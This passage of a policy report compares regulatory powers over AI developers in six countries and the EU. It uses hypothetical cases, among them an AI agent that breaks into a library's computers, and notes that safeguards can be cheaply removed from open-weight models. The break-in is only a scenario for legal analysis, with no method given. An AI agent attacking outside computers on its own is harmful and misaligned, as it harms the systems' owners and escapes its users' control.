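The case for the exemption looks stronger when a model never reaches the market. If the company later sells the model, or already uses it in a service for customers, the Commission has the better case. This dispute doesn't arise in the library break-in because the agent was already on sale. Any of the six countries that drafts its own rules should settle the question in the text, for instance by applying the duties whenever a model being tested can connect to outside computers.

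### The case in the six countries

For the three products, every country already has a responsible authority.

| Country | Hospital triage tool | Bank's credit assistant | Recruiter's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Swissmedic, Therapeutic Products Act | FINMA, Financial Market Supervision Act | Data protection commissioner, Federal Act on Data Protection |
| United Kingdom | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 | Two financial regulators, Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | ICO, Data Protection Act 2018; EHRC, Equality Act 2006 |
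| Norway | Medical Products Agency, Medical Devices Act | Finanstilsynet, Financial Supervision Act | Data protection authority, GDPR |
| Singapore | Health Sciences Authority, Health Products Act | MAS, Banking Act | Data protection commission, Personal Data Protection Act |
| Canada | Health Canada, Food and Drugs Act | Superintendent of Financial Institutions, Bank Act | Mainly provincial privacy and human rights bodies |
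| Japan | Health ministry, pharmaceuticals and medical devices law | Financial Services Agency, Banking Act | Labour ministry, Equal Employment Opportunity Act |

The medical and financial regulators can demand documents from the companies they supervise and require them to correct a product or stop using it. Regulators have weaker powers over the recruiter. Japan's labour ministry can only recommend a change, and Singapore's data protection commission can punish misuse of data but has no general power to act against an unfair ranking.

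Only the hospital is likely to produce an incident report, because makers of medical devices have to report malfunctions that cause or could cause serious harm. Banks report outages and security breaches, but a credit assistant that runs smoothly and refuses the wrong people causes neither. The recruiter has nobody to report to. All three regulators could therefore learn of the same fault from different sources months apart, or not at all.

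The second table covers the developer and the break-in. The EU appears for comparison.

| Who can act? | Demand documents from the developer | Test the model | Require an incident report | Order a correction or a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Commission, AI Act, Article 91 | Commission, Article 92 | AI Office, from the developer, Article 55 | Commission, Article 93 |
| Switzerland | Data protection commissioner, on personal data (Federal Act on Data Protection) | Nobody | Federal Office for Cybersecurity, from the library if it is a public body (Information Security Act) | Data protection commissioner, on personal data |
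| United Kingdom | ICO, on personal data (Data Protection Act 2018); financial regulators, if the Treasury designates the developer | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | ICO, from the library, if personal data leaked (UK GDPR, Article 33) | The same bodies, within the same limits |
| Norway | Data protection authority, on personal data (GDPR, Article 58) | Nobody | Data protection authority, from the library, if personal data leaked (GDPR, Article 33) | Data protection authority, on personal data (GDPR, Article 58) |
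| Singapore | Commissioner of Cybersecurity, about the break-in (Cybersecurity Act, section 19) | AI safety institute, if the developer agrees | Commissioner of Cybersecurity, only from owners of critical systems | Commissioner of Cybersecurity, for affected computers in a serious incident (section 20) |
| Canada | Privacy Commissioner, on personal data (federal privacy law) | AI safety institute, if the developer agrees | Depends on the library's province | Federal Court, on personal data, after the Privacy Commissioner has reported |
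| Japan | Cabinet Office can ask (AI Promotion Act, Article 16); privacy commission can demand, on personal data | AI Safety Institute, if the developer agrees | Privacy commission, from the library, if personal data leaked | Privacy commission, on personal data |

Nobody in the six countries can make the developer report the break-in or submit the model for testing. Data protection is the only law that applies to the developer in nearly all of them. Under it, a privacy authority can ask how the model handles personal data, but not about the agent's skill at finding flaws in websites. Developers also usually process data on behalf of their business customers, so the authority would start with the hospital or the recruiter.

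Singapore has an unexpected advantage because its Cybersecurity Act covers attacks of any origin. Investigators can question anyone who may know about the incident without first deciding whether the agent or its user was to blame. But the developer's staff are in California and may take a long time to answer a written notice from Singapore.

Financial regulators can reach furthest up the supply chain. Japan's Banking Act lets the Financial Services Agency demand reports from a bank's contractors and their subcontractors, though a company that only rents out a model may argue that it is neither. The UK Treasury can designate a company as critical to the financial system, which lets regulators demand information from it and give it directions. Designation is meant for suppliers whose failure could destabilise finance, so a developer with a single bank as its customer would not qualify.

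Planned laws would change some of these entries. When Norway adopts the AI Act, it will gain the EU's powers, to be exercised by whichever body the negotiators choose. Britain's cyber clause might apply to the developer through the hospital, since health is an essential service. Japan's amendment could cover the break-in if the model is capable enough, but it would not cover the spelling fault. Canada's 2023 amendments would have required whoever ran the agent to investigate. Switzerland has not published a draft, and Singapore is still studying safeguards.

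The EU's powers may help all six countries before any of this happens, because a developer that corrects a model for the Commission will probably correct it everywhere. But a company that withdraws a model from the EU can go on selling it in London and Tokyo, so the six countries would have to act for themselves if a model became too dangerous to use.

### Sector regulators: informed but late

Sector regulators understand the harms AI can cause in their fields better than a central AI authority would. A medical regulator knows that a triage tool does far more harm by ranking a heart attack as minor than by ranking a sprained ankle as urgent, and that tests of the tool should reflect this. A central authority would have to learn which errors do the most harm in every field.

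Critics reply that sector regulators act separately and only after harm has occurred. They act late partly because of the rules they have. Medical device law in all six countries applies before sale and requires makers to control changes to the product. The triage company should therefore rent a fixed version of the model or retest its tool after every update. The recruiter has no similar duty. Other sector laws could easily add one, provided that developers keep old versions available for long enough.

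The problem of regulators acting separately is harder to solve. If they recorded which model was behind each complaint and shared the lists, they would soon trace the complaints about the hospital, the bank and the recruiter to the same model. But none of them could order the developer to fix the fault.

### A horizontal law: reach with vague duties

A horizontal law like the EU's applies to the company that can fix the fault for everyone, but its critics find it vague. CERRE argues that the Act assumes a single model goes into a product, which then goes to users, while real products combine several models that draw on one another. If the credit assistant splits questions between two models, the bank may not know which one caused an error. The code of practice makes the largest developers' duties more concrete but does little for a company that combines several models.

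The other doubt is whether a country could enforce its law on foreign companies. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission, which suggests that large American companies will cooperate with a law backed by a market as large as the EU's, but neither has yet had to accept an order it disliked. Companies would have less reason to cooperate with a Canadian or Swiss law, even one with identical wording, and the country would need its own staff to read their answers. Even the Commission may have too few staff. The think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

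### Powers over models alone: the gap in the middle

Britain and Japan are considering regulating only the strongest models, and only for severe dangers. This would affect few companies and target risks that no sector regulator can handle, such as an agent that attacks computers on its own. Supporters think sector law should continue to handle everyday harms.

The division covers the break-in but not the spelling fault, which is too mild to count as a severe danger and has a source that sector regulators can't reach. The government could close much of this gap without regulating ordinary uses by letting any sector regulator ask the central body to question a developer, as national authorities in the EU can ask the Commission. The developer would then have to answer when three regulators found the same problem, even if nobody's life was at risk.

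### Open-weight models

If the developer had published the model's files for anyone to download, the EU's duties would still apply in full to a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Below that level, a free and open-source model is exempt from most documentation duties, but the rules on copyright and the training summary still apply.

Sector law works better for open-weight models than its critics expect. The triage company would run its own copy, so the overnight update would not have reached the hospital. The company could examine the model's files, and the medical regulator could order it to stop using the model. But if the company found a fault, it would have to repair the model itself or wait for a new version.

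A horizontal law loses most of its force once a model's files are released. The Commission could make the developer remove the files from its own page, but not from other people's computers, so the duties to evaluate the model before release matter far more than the power to recall it. The law also leaves a gap for people who modify a model, because they become its legal developer only if they use more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that, so someone who does this without selling a product is subject only to general laws such as criminal law.

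Open-weight release weakens central powers over models in the same way, but it makes testing easier. Britain's AI Security Institute needs a developer's permission to examine a closed model, but it can download and test an open-weight one freely. So can any Norwegian or Swiss regulator with enough computing power. Regulators can't recall a released model, but they can use the test results to show hospitals and banks which weaknesses to fix first.

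If someone used a downloaded copy to break into the library, investigators would have to find that person. The developer might not know the copy existed.

### Developers with no local office

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used Italians' personal data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. So on 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, though anyone in Italy could still download the model's files.

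An Italian order has little force against a company with no office in Italy, but an authority can put pressure on Apple's and Google's app stores because both companies do business there. Governments in the six countries could put similar pressure on large cloud companies, which have offices in all six and host many open-weight models for business customers. The EU Act doesn't do this directly, because under the Commission's guidelines a platform that merely hosts a model does not become its legal developer. A country drafting its own law could require hosts to remove a model after an official finding that it is dangerous. That would stop casual use and most business use, but it would do little to stop a determined attacker.

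The EU also requires foreign developers to appoint a representative inside the Union before they sell a general-purpose model there, except for free and open-source models below the upper tier. Swiss data protection law has a similar rule for some foreign companies that handle a lot of personal data. A representative gives the authority a local address for correspondence, but cannot fix a model or pay a fine that the developer refuses to pay.

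Sector law depends least on where a model's developer is based, because the hospitals, banks and recruiters that use the model are local, and their regulators can order them to stop without contacting anyone abroad. But these local customers then bear all the consequences of a foreign company's mistake, and a hospital may have no other triage tool ready.
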